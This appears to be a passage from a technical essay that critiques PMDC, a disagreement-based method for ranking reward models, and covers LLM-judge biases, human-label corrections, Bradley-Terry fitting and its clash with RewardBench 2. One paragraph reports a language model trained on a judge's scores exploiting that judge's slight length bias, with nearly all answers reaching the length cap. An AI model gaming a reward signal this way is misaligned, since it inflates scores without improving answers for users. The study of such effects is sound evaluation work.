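Length bias doesn't cancel, because length affects some reward models' scores more than others'. The evidence on its size is mixed. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, though they warn that they used only one prompt template. *PRIMEAPE* isolates the bias better by using pairs that people rated as ties. When the judge picked a winner anyway, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

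A bias that looks negligible in an audit can also matter a lot once something searches for high scores. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small language model on scores from gpt-oss-120b, whose length correlation in the audit was only 0.0024. After training, 97% of the answers reached the limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4%. The comparison with PMDC isn't exact, because this judge scored single answers against written criteria, but PMDC also searches for extremes.

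Formatting can shift the ranking in the same way. In the cat case, Luo and colleagues attribute the oracle's choice partly to "better formatting". A reward model that gives higher scores to responses with headings and bold text would rank higher under an oracle that does the same.

Judges may also favour their own writing, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that this is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compares how a judge ranks its own answers with how others rank the same answers. If the judge gives them an average rank of 1.8 and others give them 2.5, the quality of the answers can't explain the gap.

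If Claude was among the 20 undisclosed language models that wrote PMDC's answers, the oracle's self-preference would favour reward models that give Claude's style high scores. Even if it wasn't, the oracle could favour answers that resemble its own.

### Getting better verdicts

Asking about each pair in both orders would remove most of the order bias. A panel of judges could reduce errors that only one judge makes, and Luo and colleagues suggest this for future work. By their figures, though, a panel of these three judges would gain little. The judges' errors overlap so much that a majority vote would still differ from the researchers on at least nine of the 200 pairs, compared with 11 for Claude alone.

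Disagreement between judges may be more useful as a reason to drop a pair. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues averaged two judges' scores during training, the language model scored 0.307 on a medical test, compared with 0.338 when it was trained with the better judge alone. When they also excluded the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, it scored 0.347. In PMDC's check, dropping the ten pairs on which Claude and Gemini disagreed would reduce the error rate from 5.5% to 4.2%, but would leave the eight errors the two judges shared.

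Allowing ties would address a different problem. When two options seem equally good, a forced choice lets small biases determine the winner. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) already let judges declare a tie, and Feng and colleagues let the people who judged their competition do the same. Ties can be common, as in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, where people called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good.

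But judges may need more than a tie option. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 matches 84.3% of the preferences but has a kappa of only 0.44. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, but correcting for chance with three equally common verdicts would lower 0.843 only to about 0.76. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 84.3% leaves out.

An evaluator can also identify near-ties from the probability that the judge gives each verdict. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), this probability was between 20% and 80% on 43% of pairs, so asking the judge only once would hide a lot of uncertainty.

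For mathematics and programming, a program could often check which answer is right, much as RewardBench 2 does for some of its instructions. This would help because Claude Sonnet 4 matched only 81.7% of the labels in JudgeBench, though the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6% and 96.4%. But a competition limited to checkable answers would leave out matters of taste.

### Correcting the verdicts with human labels

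An evaluator can instead accept that the oracle makes mistakes and use a small set of human verdicts to correct the win rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with the judge's two error rates, which are how often it marks a true win as a loss and how often it marks a true loss as a win. If both are 6%, reversing the earlier formula gives a corrected win rate of (0.764 − 0.06) / 0.88 = 0.80.

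These rates must come from the comparison the evaluator wants to correct. In the length example, the oracle gives A 86% of the wins when the true share is 80%. An evaluator who assumed random errors at the overall rate of 6% would adjust the 86% to 91%, which is further from the truth.

Prediction-powered inference, the method behind the earlier correction with a cheap and an expensive judge, avoids this problem by subtracting the oracle's net error, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the two error rates. If people review 50 random pairs and find that the oracle gave A three wins too many, the net error is six percentage points, and 86% becomes 80%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected rate is right on average.

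In PMDC, a length bias helps some reward models and hurts others, so each comparison would need its own human sample. With only ten contested pairs per comparison, sampling saves no work, because people could judge them all. The three researchers made 600 judgements to check 200 pairs, more than the 450 needed to judge every contested pair once.

With 100 pairs per comparison, there would be 4,500 pairs to judge, and judging only a sample starts to make sense. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings where the LLM judge's ratings predict human ratings poorly. In PMDC, those might be pairs with very different lengths or pairs on which several judges disagree. The evaluator would then have to reweight the results, as in active testing.

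Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction was even smaller.

PMDC's top reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, comes close to this case. It agrees with the oracle on 91.6% of its contested pairs, while the oracle agrees with people on 94.5%. If the oracle's errors raised and lowered the model's agreement rate equally, 100 human labels with the simple correction would be about as precise as 140 without it. For a reward model with an agreement rate near 50%, they would be about as precise as 450. The correction therefore helps least with the top-ranked model.

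Even a perfect correction only brings the result closer to the verdicts of the people who labelled the sample. If they are three researchers from one field who like thorough answers, the corrected ranking will favour reward models that give such answers high scores.

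## How verdicts become a ranking, and what the ranking means

Once the oracle has judged every contested pair, PMDC has a table in which each entry counts the wins of the row's reward model over the column's. Luo and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model to this table, which gives each reward model a single strength, ξ. The predicted probability that model i beats model j depends on the difference between their strengths. The paper prints the exponent in the formula as ξi − ξi instead of ξj − ξi. This must be a misprint, because the printed exponent is always zero and would give every model a 50% chance of beating any other.

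The fitted strengths are the ones that maximise

Σ [wij × log P(i beats j) + wji × log P(j beats i)] − λ × Σ ξ²

where wij is the number of times i beat j, and the first sum runs over all pairs of models. The first part, the log-likelihood, is higher the better the predictions match the recorded wins. The second part is a penalty on large strengths, and Luo and colleagues set λ to one millionth.

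### Fitting three models by hand

Suppose the oracle judges ten contested pairs for every two of three reward models, with these invented results:

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| B | 2 | – | 8 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 2 | – | 4 |

Without the penalty, the likelihood is highest when each model's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If A's predicted total were 15 and its actual total were higher, raising A's strength would improve the fit.

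As with reward scores, only the differences between strengths matter, so the evaluator has to fix one of them, and here B gets 0. The table is symmetrical, so A is as far above B as C is below it. A therefore has strength x and C has −x, and only x remains to be found.

| Trial value of x | A's predicted wins over B | A's predicted wins over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 15.7 |
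| 1.00 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.97 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 16.0 |

The strengths are therefore 0.97, 0 and −0.97. The fit reproduces each competitor's total wins, but not its wins against each opponent. A won eight times against each opponent, while the fit predicts more wins over C than over B because C is weaker. A model with one strength per competitor can't represent a competitor that does equally well against strong and weak opponents.

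### When one model wins everything

If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, no finite strength would be high enough, because each increase would bring its predicted total closer to 20 without reaching it. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes this problem and notes that it also arises when a group of models wins every comparison against the rest. In general, the strengths are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every model to every other, a condition that *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) traces to a 1957 paper by Ford. With only ten contested pairs per comparison, a run could easily fail to meet this condition.

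The penalty guarantees an answer but also affects it. Suppose two models meet ten times, one wins every time, and the loser's strength is fixed at 0. With PMDC's penalty, the winner gets a strength of about 12.9. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which ranks language models, sets λ to 0.01. With that value, the same ten wins would give the winner a strength of only about 4.7.

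The penalty probably made no practical difference to PMDC's published ranking. The strengths in that ranking span only about 3.5, and a broken chain would have left a much wider gap somewhere.

### The ranking of ten reward models

ArmoRM's strength is fixed at zero. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives each model's average probability of beating the other nine, calculated from the published strengths.

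| Rank | Reward model | Strength | Oracle agreement rate | Average predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 0.753 | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.000 | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1% | 44.2% |
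| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | −0.507 | 36.7% | 36.8% |
| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9% | 25.1% |

The first model is 1.217 above the second, so the formula predicts that it wins about 77% of their contested pairs. Against the last model, the prediction is about 97%. URM is only 0.065 above ArmoRM, which gives it a 52% chance of winning a contested pair between them.

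The last two columns differ by at most 0.4 percentage points because both are essentially counts of wins. Every reward model is compared with every other on the same number of contested pairs, and nearly every pair produces a win. Luo and colleagues take the fact that strengths and agreement rates rise together as confirmation that the ranking is reliable, but the two columns would match almost as closely if coin tosses had decided every verdict.

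In a balanced tournament like this, the Bradley-Terry model ranks competitors in the same order as their number of wins, so PMDC would have produced the same ranking by counting wins. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) presents the model as a natural way to extend ranking by wins to tournaments where some competitors play more matches or face stronger opponents.

### What an agreement rate of 50% means

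The agreement rates are relative, although Luo and colleagues write that they measure "absolute reliability on contentious samples". Nearly every contested pair gives one model a match and the other a miss, so ten reward models would average about 50% whether they were all excellent or all terrible.

A model's rate also depends on which models the evaluator compares it with, even when its scores stay the same. According to the fitted strengths, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's rate would rise from 44% to about 64% if it were compared only with the four models ranked below it. ArmoRM's would fall from 48% to about 27% if it were compared only with the four ranked above it.

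A developer therefore can't use a rate of 91.6% to decide whether a reward model is good enough, or compare it with a rate from another competition. Both tasks require a measure that doesn't depend on the other competitors, such as accuracy on a random sample of pairs.

### How many ranks one run can separate

With the default of ten contested pairs per comparison, each reward model has 90 pairs in total. A rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 5.3 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Two models would have to be about 15 points apart for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Ranks four to eight span only 13 points, so a single run of this size could not put them in order. It also couldn't reliably separate second place from third.

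The published rates, though, are consistent with 900 pairs per model rather than 90. With 900 pairs, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points, so differences of about five points are meaningful. The first three places are then clearly separate, but URM and ArmoRM remain indistinguishable, as do the seventh and eighth models and the last two.

Even these figures assume that the contested pairs are independent. One oddly scored answer can produce four contested pairs, which will often have the same outcome. In the extreme case where all 900 pairs came in groups of four with the same outcome, they would provide only as much evidence as 225 independent pairs, and the standard error would double to 3.3 points.

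Luo and colleagues give ranks for five repeated runs but no confidence intervals for the strengths. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare answers to scientific questions, computes such intervals by drawing 100 random resamples of its comparisons and refitting the ranking each time. In PMDC, an evaluator could resample whole prompts, so that all the pairs from one odd answer enter or leave the sample together.

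### A few verdicts can swap two ranks

Confidence intervals describe how much a ranking could vary by chance. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied a harsher test, looking for the fewest comparisons they could remove to change the order. Because trying every subset would take far too long, their method estimates how much each comparison contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential ones, and refits the whole ranking to check that the order changes.

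On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that had come second lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Such an upset has a large effect on the ranking because the fit had predicted a near-certain win. MT-Bench was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes or 40 of 2,400 verdicts from a language model. Huang, Shen and colleagues suspect that MT-Bench's expert annotators and carefully written questions explain the difference.

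PMDC's totals allow a similar calculation, assuming 900 contested pairs per model. The seventh model agreed with the oracle 338 times and the eighth 330 times, so reversing five verdicts on the pairs they contested with each other would swap their ranks. The top model leads the second by 151 agreements, so swapping those two would take 76 reversals. If the oracle differs from people as often as it did in the check on 200 pairs, human judges would reverse about 250 of the 4,500 verdicts. That could change the order of close neighbours, but first place is safe unless the reversals are heavily concentrated in one comparison.

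### Cycles

A ranking on one scale assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. PMDC's selection makes this assumption less safe than it is for an ordinary test set.

Reward models scored on a shared test set can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If A is five points more accurate than B, and B is three points more accurate than C, then A is eight points more accurate than C. Cycles can occur in PMDC because it compares A and B on the pairs where those two models differ most, and B and C on a different set of pairs.

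In this invented example, a positive number is a margin in favour of the better answer:

| Kind of response pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer breaks off early | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| One answer has a calculation error | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| One answer flatters the user | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

A and B differ most, by 0.9, on answers that break off early, where only A is right. B and C differ most on calculation errors, where only B is right. C and A differ most on flattery, where only C is right. If the pool has at least ten pairs of each kind, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 10 to 0.

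The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength, so it predicts a 50% chance of winning in every comparison. Equal strengths are fair, since each model is right on one kind of pair, but every prediction is wrong, and the ranking doesn't show that each model has a different weakness. An evaluator can detect the wrong predictions by comparing the predicted win rates with the observed ones. Luo and colleagues publish the observed rates as a heatmap but don't report how well the strengths reproduce them.

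The oracle can also produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three language models, two at a time. Its preferences formed cycles on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, produced cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts regardless of how similar the models were. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also cites evidence that cycles are more common when the items are close in quality, as some contested pairs are.

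If an oracle prefers answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, any reward model must disagree with at least one of these verdicts, because scoring 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 means scoring 1 above 3. Some apparent reward model errors may therefore be the oracle's inconsistency.

Most such inconsistencies disappear in averages. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, they found no cycle among 20 language models. The win rates still didn't fit a single scale perfectly, and a ranking based on win rates against one fixed opponent changed with the choice of opponent. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. PMDC already compares every model with every other, but it averages over only the most extreme pairs, so inconsistencies are less likely to cancel out.

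### Elo and the order of results

Feng and colleagues ranked language models with Elo ratings, which change after every comparison. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, a result can move a rating by up to 32 points, and each model wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B then gains 17.5 points for beating a higher-rated model and finishes ahead, at 1001.5 to 998.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit uses both results at once and gives the two models equal strengths.

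*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that each Elo update is one step towards the Bradley-Terry solution, based on a single result. The next result moves the ratings in another direction, so they rarely settle. Averaging over many random orderings of the results, as Feng and colleagues did, makes the ratings more stable, but fitting all the results together removes the dependence on order.

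In Liu, Li and colleagues' data, Elo ranked the language model Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while the Bradley-Terry fit ranked Vicuna higher. They favor the Bradley-Terry ranking because Koala had won many matches against weak opponents. But their counts don't clearly favor either model. Against stronger models, Vicuna won 24% of its decided matches and Koala won 18%, while against weaker models, Koala won 71% and Vicuna won 61%. Which of the two is better depends on the opponents, and a single strength score for each model can't represent that.

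The full method, am-ELO, also estimates each annotator's ability and gives less weight to annotators whose votes fit the overall ranking poorly. This would not help with PMDC's single oracle. With a panel of judges, it could identify a careless one, but it would also reduce the influence of a judge who was right when the others shared a bias.

### Too many pairs of models

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of reward models. With ten contested pairs per comparison, ranking 100 reward models would take 49,500 verdicts, and adding one more model would take another 1,000.

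A ranking doesn't require comparing every pair of models. Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical lower limit on the number of random comparisons needed to estimate the strengths of N models, which grows in proportion to N × log N. Xu and colleagues propose a schedule for adding a model to an existing ranking, based partly on binary search. After each result, they refit the strengths and choose an opponent whose strength is close to the new model's estimated strength. The number of opponents is the base-2 logarithm of the number of models, rounded up, so a ranking of 100 models needs seven. In PMDC, a new model would then need 70 verdicts, but its agreement rate would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

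Developers usually want to know which reward model is best, but PMDC collects as many verdicts comparing the ninth and tenth models as comparing the first and second. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) study how to concentrate human judgements on the leading models. Their simplest good method first evaluates every model on five items, then chooses each next model to evaluate with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With 15 models, the leader would get about 30% of the later judgements and the last model 2%, compared with 6.7% each under an even split.

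In a simulation on 37 existing evaluations of machine translation, a rank correlation that gives most weight to the top places averaged 0.951 with this method and 0.924 when every model got the same number of judgements. The gain is modest, and people in these evaluations scored one translation at a time instead of choosing between two answers.

An evaluator could adapt the idea by running PMDC with ten contested pairs per comparison, then raising the number to 100 only for the three comparisons among the top three models. This would take 270 extra verdicts, compared with 4,050 for all 45 comparisons. Ranking the models by wins would no longer be fair, because the top three would have faced strong opponents more often. The Bradley-Terry model would then be useful, because it accounts for the strength of each opponent.

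The additional pairs would also come from further down the list of discrepancies, so the leaders would be compared on milder disagreements than the other models. Zouhar and colleagues had a similar problem when they sorted their items from easy to hard. Models with more judgements were then judged on harder items, and the correlation for the rank-based method fell to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal allocation. When they estimated each item's difficulty and corrected for it, the correlation rose back to 0.903.

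## Why the disagreement ranking contradicts the fixed test set

PMDC ranks Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B last of ten reward models, while the same model leads RewardBench 2 with a score of 84.1. The other models' ranks also differ between the two tests.

| PMDC rank | Reward model | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | – |
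| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 66.5 |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 |
| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | – |
| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 |

Seven of these scores come from Malik and colleagues. Their list of top models stops at 72.5, so the two models without a score probably fall below that. ArmoRM's score comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Skywork's second series. That paper also gives the leader 84.1. Its score for the Qwen3 model is slightly different (78.2), which suggests a separate run. This makes the 74.5 that Huang and colleagues reported for the leader look even more like a mistake.

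The rank correlation between the two tests is −0.32 over the seven models in Malik and colleagues' list, and −0.29 with ArmoRM added. If the two missing models score below 72.5, the correlation over all ten is between −0.22 and −0.10. With so few models, these values suggest that the rankings are unrelated rather than reversed.

Almost all of the contradiction comes from the three V2 models, which rank first, second and fifth among the eight models with known RewardBench 2 scores, but seventh, ninth and tenth in PMDC. For the other five models, the rank correlation between RewardBench 2 and PMDC is 0.8.

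### What the divergence can prove

Luo and colleagues write that the divergence "validates PMDC's core methodological premise". They argue that a fixed test set measures recall on familiar data, while PMDC finds the unusual cases on which a model fails. They conclude from the V2 model's fall that fixed tests overestimate its robustness.

But a faulty method would also produce a different ranking. A random ordering of the eight models with known scores would contradict RewardBench 2 at least this much about a quarter of the time. The disagreement shows that at least one of the tests is a poor guide to something, but not which test or to what. Finding out would require a third measurement, and Luo and colleagues report no best-of-N results and train no language model with any of the ten reward models.

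PMDC's order also looks odd in places. The fitted strengths imply that the DeBERTa model, a 2023 model with about 0.4 billion parameters, would win about 63% of its contested pairs against the leader of RewardBench 2. This is possible if the newer model has a few extreme weaknesses, but it's surprising enough to need confirmation.

### Did the V2 models overfit?

Liu and colleagues trained the V2 series on 26 million response pairs selected from 40 million public ones. People first checked a small set of pairs using search engines and language models. The developers trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar unchecked pairs. Language models then labelled these, using human-checked examples in their prompts. After eight rounds of this, the developers used the resulting reward models and language-model judges to filter tens of millions of further pairs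 automatically.

So much public training data could easily include test questions. But if the V2 models had only memorised one test, they should do well on it and not on others. The table shows their accuracy on seven tests. The Gemma column shows version 0.2 of PMDC's winner, which scores almost the same as the original on RewardBench 2.

| Test | V2-Llama-3.1-8B | V2-Qwen3-8B | V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | ArmoRM |
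|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 90.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 78.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 77.3 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| Verifiable answers from five tests | 83.4 | 75.1 | 72.1 | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| RMB | 86.4 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 73.4 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 59.7 |

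V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads on every test, and all three V2 models beat the Gemma model on five of the seven. The third row, agreement with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, matters most here because this kind of accuracy best predicted the quality of the trained language models in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

The seven tests are not fully independent, since RM-Bench reuses prompts from the first RewardBench. Liu and colleagues also tracked the average score on six of the tests during a preliminary training run, so they could have tuned their methods to those tests. The seventh, RewardBench 2, didn't exist yet. It consists mostly of previously unreleased prompts, and V2-Llama-3.1-8B still came first on it. This makes overfitting less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the final models appeared shortly after RewardBench 2. The strongest evidence for overfitting comes from Wang's edited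 JudgeBench items, on which V2-Llama-3.1-8B lost at most 5.9 points.

Overfitting also doesn't fully explain the contradiction. It could give a mediocre reward model an excellent score on a fixed test set, but PMDC ranks V2-Llama-3.1-8B below nine others, including older and smaller ones. To rank that low, it would have to be worse than they are on new pairs.

### How the V2 models have done in use

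RMB includes a best-of-N test, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers. V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 82.5% on it, compared with 61.5% for the Gemma model. In another test by Liu and colleagues, the reward models chose among answers to questions with verifiable solutions. V2-Llama-3.1-8B beat every reward model from outside the series, and its results kept improving as the number of answers grew. These are the developers' own results, but picking the best answer is one of the uses in which PMDC's ranking should predict performance.

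A team at Amazon also used a V2 model to train a language model with 106 billion parameters (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Rufus-Air*). The last of the eight training stages was reinforcement learning with V2-Qwen3-8B, seventh in PMDC's ranking, as the reward model. The team then tested the trained model on Arena-Hard v2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4.

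| Arena-Hard v2 | Before the last stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which was also PMDC's oracle. In PMDC, it had rejected V2-Qwen3-8B's choice on 62% of the contested pairs. If its preferences were generally opposed to this reward model's, training on the reward model's scores should have lowered the win rates. The win rates rose instead, and the other monitored scores changed by at most 1.3 points.

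However, the reward model was unreliable on prompts with complex instructions, and training on more varied prompts made the language model worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. Chang and colleagues therefore used simpler prompts and added a penalty for long answers, which may have contributed to the gain. They tried no other reward model in this stage, so PMDC's winner might have done even better.

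Results were less favourable in Ma, Gao and colleagues' small experiment with personal preferences. The V2 models helped in best-of-16, but in PPO they helped little or even did harm, though PPO was run without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Frick and colleagues' training experiment included three of PMDC's other models, and neither ranking predicted its results. ArmoRM produced the best language model of the three and PMDC's top-ranked model produced the worst, which is the reverse of their order on RewardBench 2. PMDC did correctly rank ArmoRM above Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The differences were too small to draw much of a conclusion about either test.

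### A bias towards short answers?

Luo and colleagues offer another reason for the V2 models' losses. They write that some reward models prefer short answers even when a question needs a detailed one, and they describe V2 models as biased against comprehensive answers. A V2 model loses each of the five contested pairs they print. The table gives approximate word counts for four of them. (The answers about hot metal are too heavily abridged to compare.)

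| Prompt | V2 model's choice | Oracle's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The lemming and the cliff | 200 words | 260 words |
| A poem for Women's Day | 160 words | 180 words |
| An aggressive cat | 190 words | 160 words |
| AI in healthcare | 185 words | 175 words |

The V2 model chose the shorter answer twice and the longer one twice, which doesn't support a general preference for brevity. The healthcare answers are nearly the same length, though, and may also be abridged. In the cat case, according to the printed scores, the V2 model strongly preferred an answer that the paper labels "Comprehensive Analysis", while the oracle chose the more concise one. This is the opposite of the bias against comprehensive answers that the caption describes.

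Larger samples also provide no evidence that the reward model favours short answers. Before training, Chang and colleagues used V2-Qwen3-8B to score three sets of human preference data. In all three, the preferred answers were on average 8% to 69% longer than the rejected ones, and the reward model gave them higher scores. This doesn't show that the model rewards length itself, since the preferred answers were presumably also better.

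The four printed cases look more like differences of taste. Luo and colleagues concede that the V2 model's choice in the lemming case is factually correct, but criticise it for not explaining where the myth comes from. The chosen answer does name the 1958 Disney film that spread the myth, and mentions that the scene was staged. Both cat answers select the same option. In the poem case, the V2 model preferred a poem with regular rhymes, and the oracle preferred one in looser verse that ends two lines of the same stanza with "attitude". Many people would also prefer the poem with regular rhymes.

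RM-Bench provides some evidence that style contributes to the ranking. In its hardest setting, the right answer is plain and the wrong one is longer or more elaborately formatted. V2-Llama-3.1-8B picks the right answer 86.5% of the time. The updated version of PMDC's winner does so only 42.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing, although it scores 88.9% when style favours the right answer. Six of PMDC's ten models have scores in the hardest setting, if we count later versions of two of them. Among these six, models with higher scores tend to rank lower in PMDC, with a rank correlation of −0.89.

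An oracle that favors elaborate answers could produce this pattern. If two answers are equally correct, a reward model that scores the more elaborate one higher would win, and a model that gives little weight to style would sometimes lose. But the three V2 models have the three highest scores in the hardest setting, so anything else they have in common could also explain the correlation. RMB's labels also come from language-model judges, and V2 models agree with those labels well. For the style explanation to hold, the oracle's bias would therefore have to matter more on contested pairs than on ordinary ones.

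The answers in the pool could also favour some reward models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on, or from its relatives. PMDC's top two reward models are both built on Gemma 2, so they would benefit if the pool contained many answers from Gemma or similar models and the oracle rated those answers highly. Nobody outside the project can check this without the names of the 20 language models.

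### Whose margins select the pairs

The earlier toy model showed that a reward model with widely spread scores can largely determine which pairs PMDC selects. The printed cases are consistent with this happening to the V2 models.

| Prompt | Size of V2 model's margin | Size of opponent's margin | V2 model's share of the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lemming and the cliff | 0.588 | 0.149 | 80% |
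| A poem for Women's Day | 0.428 | 0.192 | 69% |
| An aggressive cat | 0.533 | 0.066 | 89% |
| AI in healthcare | 0.540 | 0.290 | 65% |
| Light from hot metal | 0.097 | 0.673 | 13% |

In the first four cases, the V2 model has a strong preference and its opponent has a milder one. If this is typical, PMDC mostly tests the V2 models on their own most extreme preferences, and many of the same response pairs may appear in a V2 model's comparisons with all nine opponents. A few badly scored answers could then make the model lose many comparisons, even if it ranks ordinary answers better than its opponents do.

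But a wide spread alone doesn't explain the losses. In the toy model, the reward model with the wider spread won most of the contested pairs, because a large margin was more likely to be right. For the V2 models to lose, their largest margins would have to be mostly wrong, or at least mostly contrary to the oracle's preferences. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found shows that V2-Llama-3.1-8B can make extreme errors, but they searched for such text deliberately, while PMDC's pool contains ordinary answers.

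It's also unclear whether the V2 models' margins really are wider after rescaling. PMDC divides by the range of scores across all prompts, even though it compares only answers to the same prompt. In the data from Chang and colleagues, V2-Qwen3-8B's average scores differ by up to 25 points between types of prompts and answers, but by only 4 to 7 points between preferred and rejected answers in the same data set. A large difference between prompts stretches the range and shrinks the rescaled margins. The spread explanation would then hold only if the other models' margins shrank even more. Luo and colleagues could settle this by publishing the standard deviation of each model's rescaled margins.

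### Different skills

The two tests could also disagree because they cover different skills. V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads PMDC's winner by 8.3 points on RewardBench 2, and about half of that lead comes from precise instruction following, where it scores 66.3 and PMDC's winner scores 40.3. PMDC's six prompt sources focus on other tasks, so a reward model has few chances to benefit from this skill there.

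Even without that domain, V2-Llama-3.1-8B would still lead by about five points. It is ahead by 10.9 points on factuality and 7.1 on mathematics, both of which matter for many of PMDC's prompts. Different content could shrink its lead in PMDC but is unlikely to explain why it ranks last there.

### Training on the contested pairs

Luo and colleagues also tried to show that the contested pairs are useful for training. They trained a reward model based on ArmoRM, fine-tuned it on 4,500 contested pairs labeled with the oracle's verdicts, and tested it on RewardBench 2 before and after fine-tuning.

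| Domain | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 57.0 | 64.1 | +7.1 |
| Mathematics | 51.6 | 56.1 | +4.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 36.6 | 38.1 | +1.5 |
| Factuality | 53.4 | 54.5 | +1.1 |
| Safety | 78.0 | 76.4 | −1.6 |
| Focus | 64.2 | 58.8 | −5.4 |
| Overall, as printed | 56.8 | 59.9 | +3.1 |

The last row contains an error. RewardBench 2's overall score is the plain average of the six domains, which is 56.8 before fine-tuning and 58.0 after, so the gain is 1.2 points, not 3.1.

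Nearly all of that gain comes from ties, a domain with only 102 prompts. The changes in the other five domains add up to 0.1 points. If each prompt counted equally, the overall score would fall slightly, from 60.8 to 60.2. The gain in mathematics is about eight correct prompts, and the loss in focus is about 27.

The drop in focus may have occurred because the reward model learned to favour polished answers, since the wrong answers in that domain are often well written but respond to a slightly different question. Luo and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the small size and limited coverage of the training data. A single training run isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

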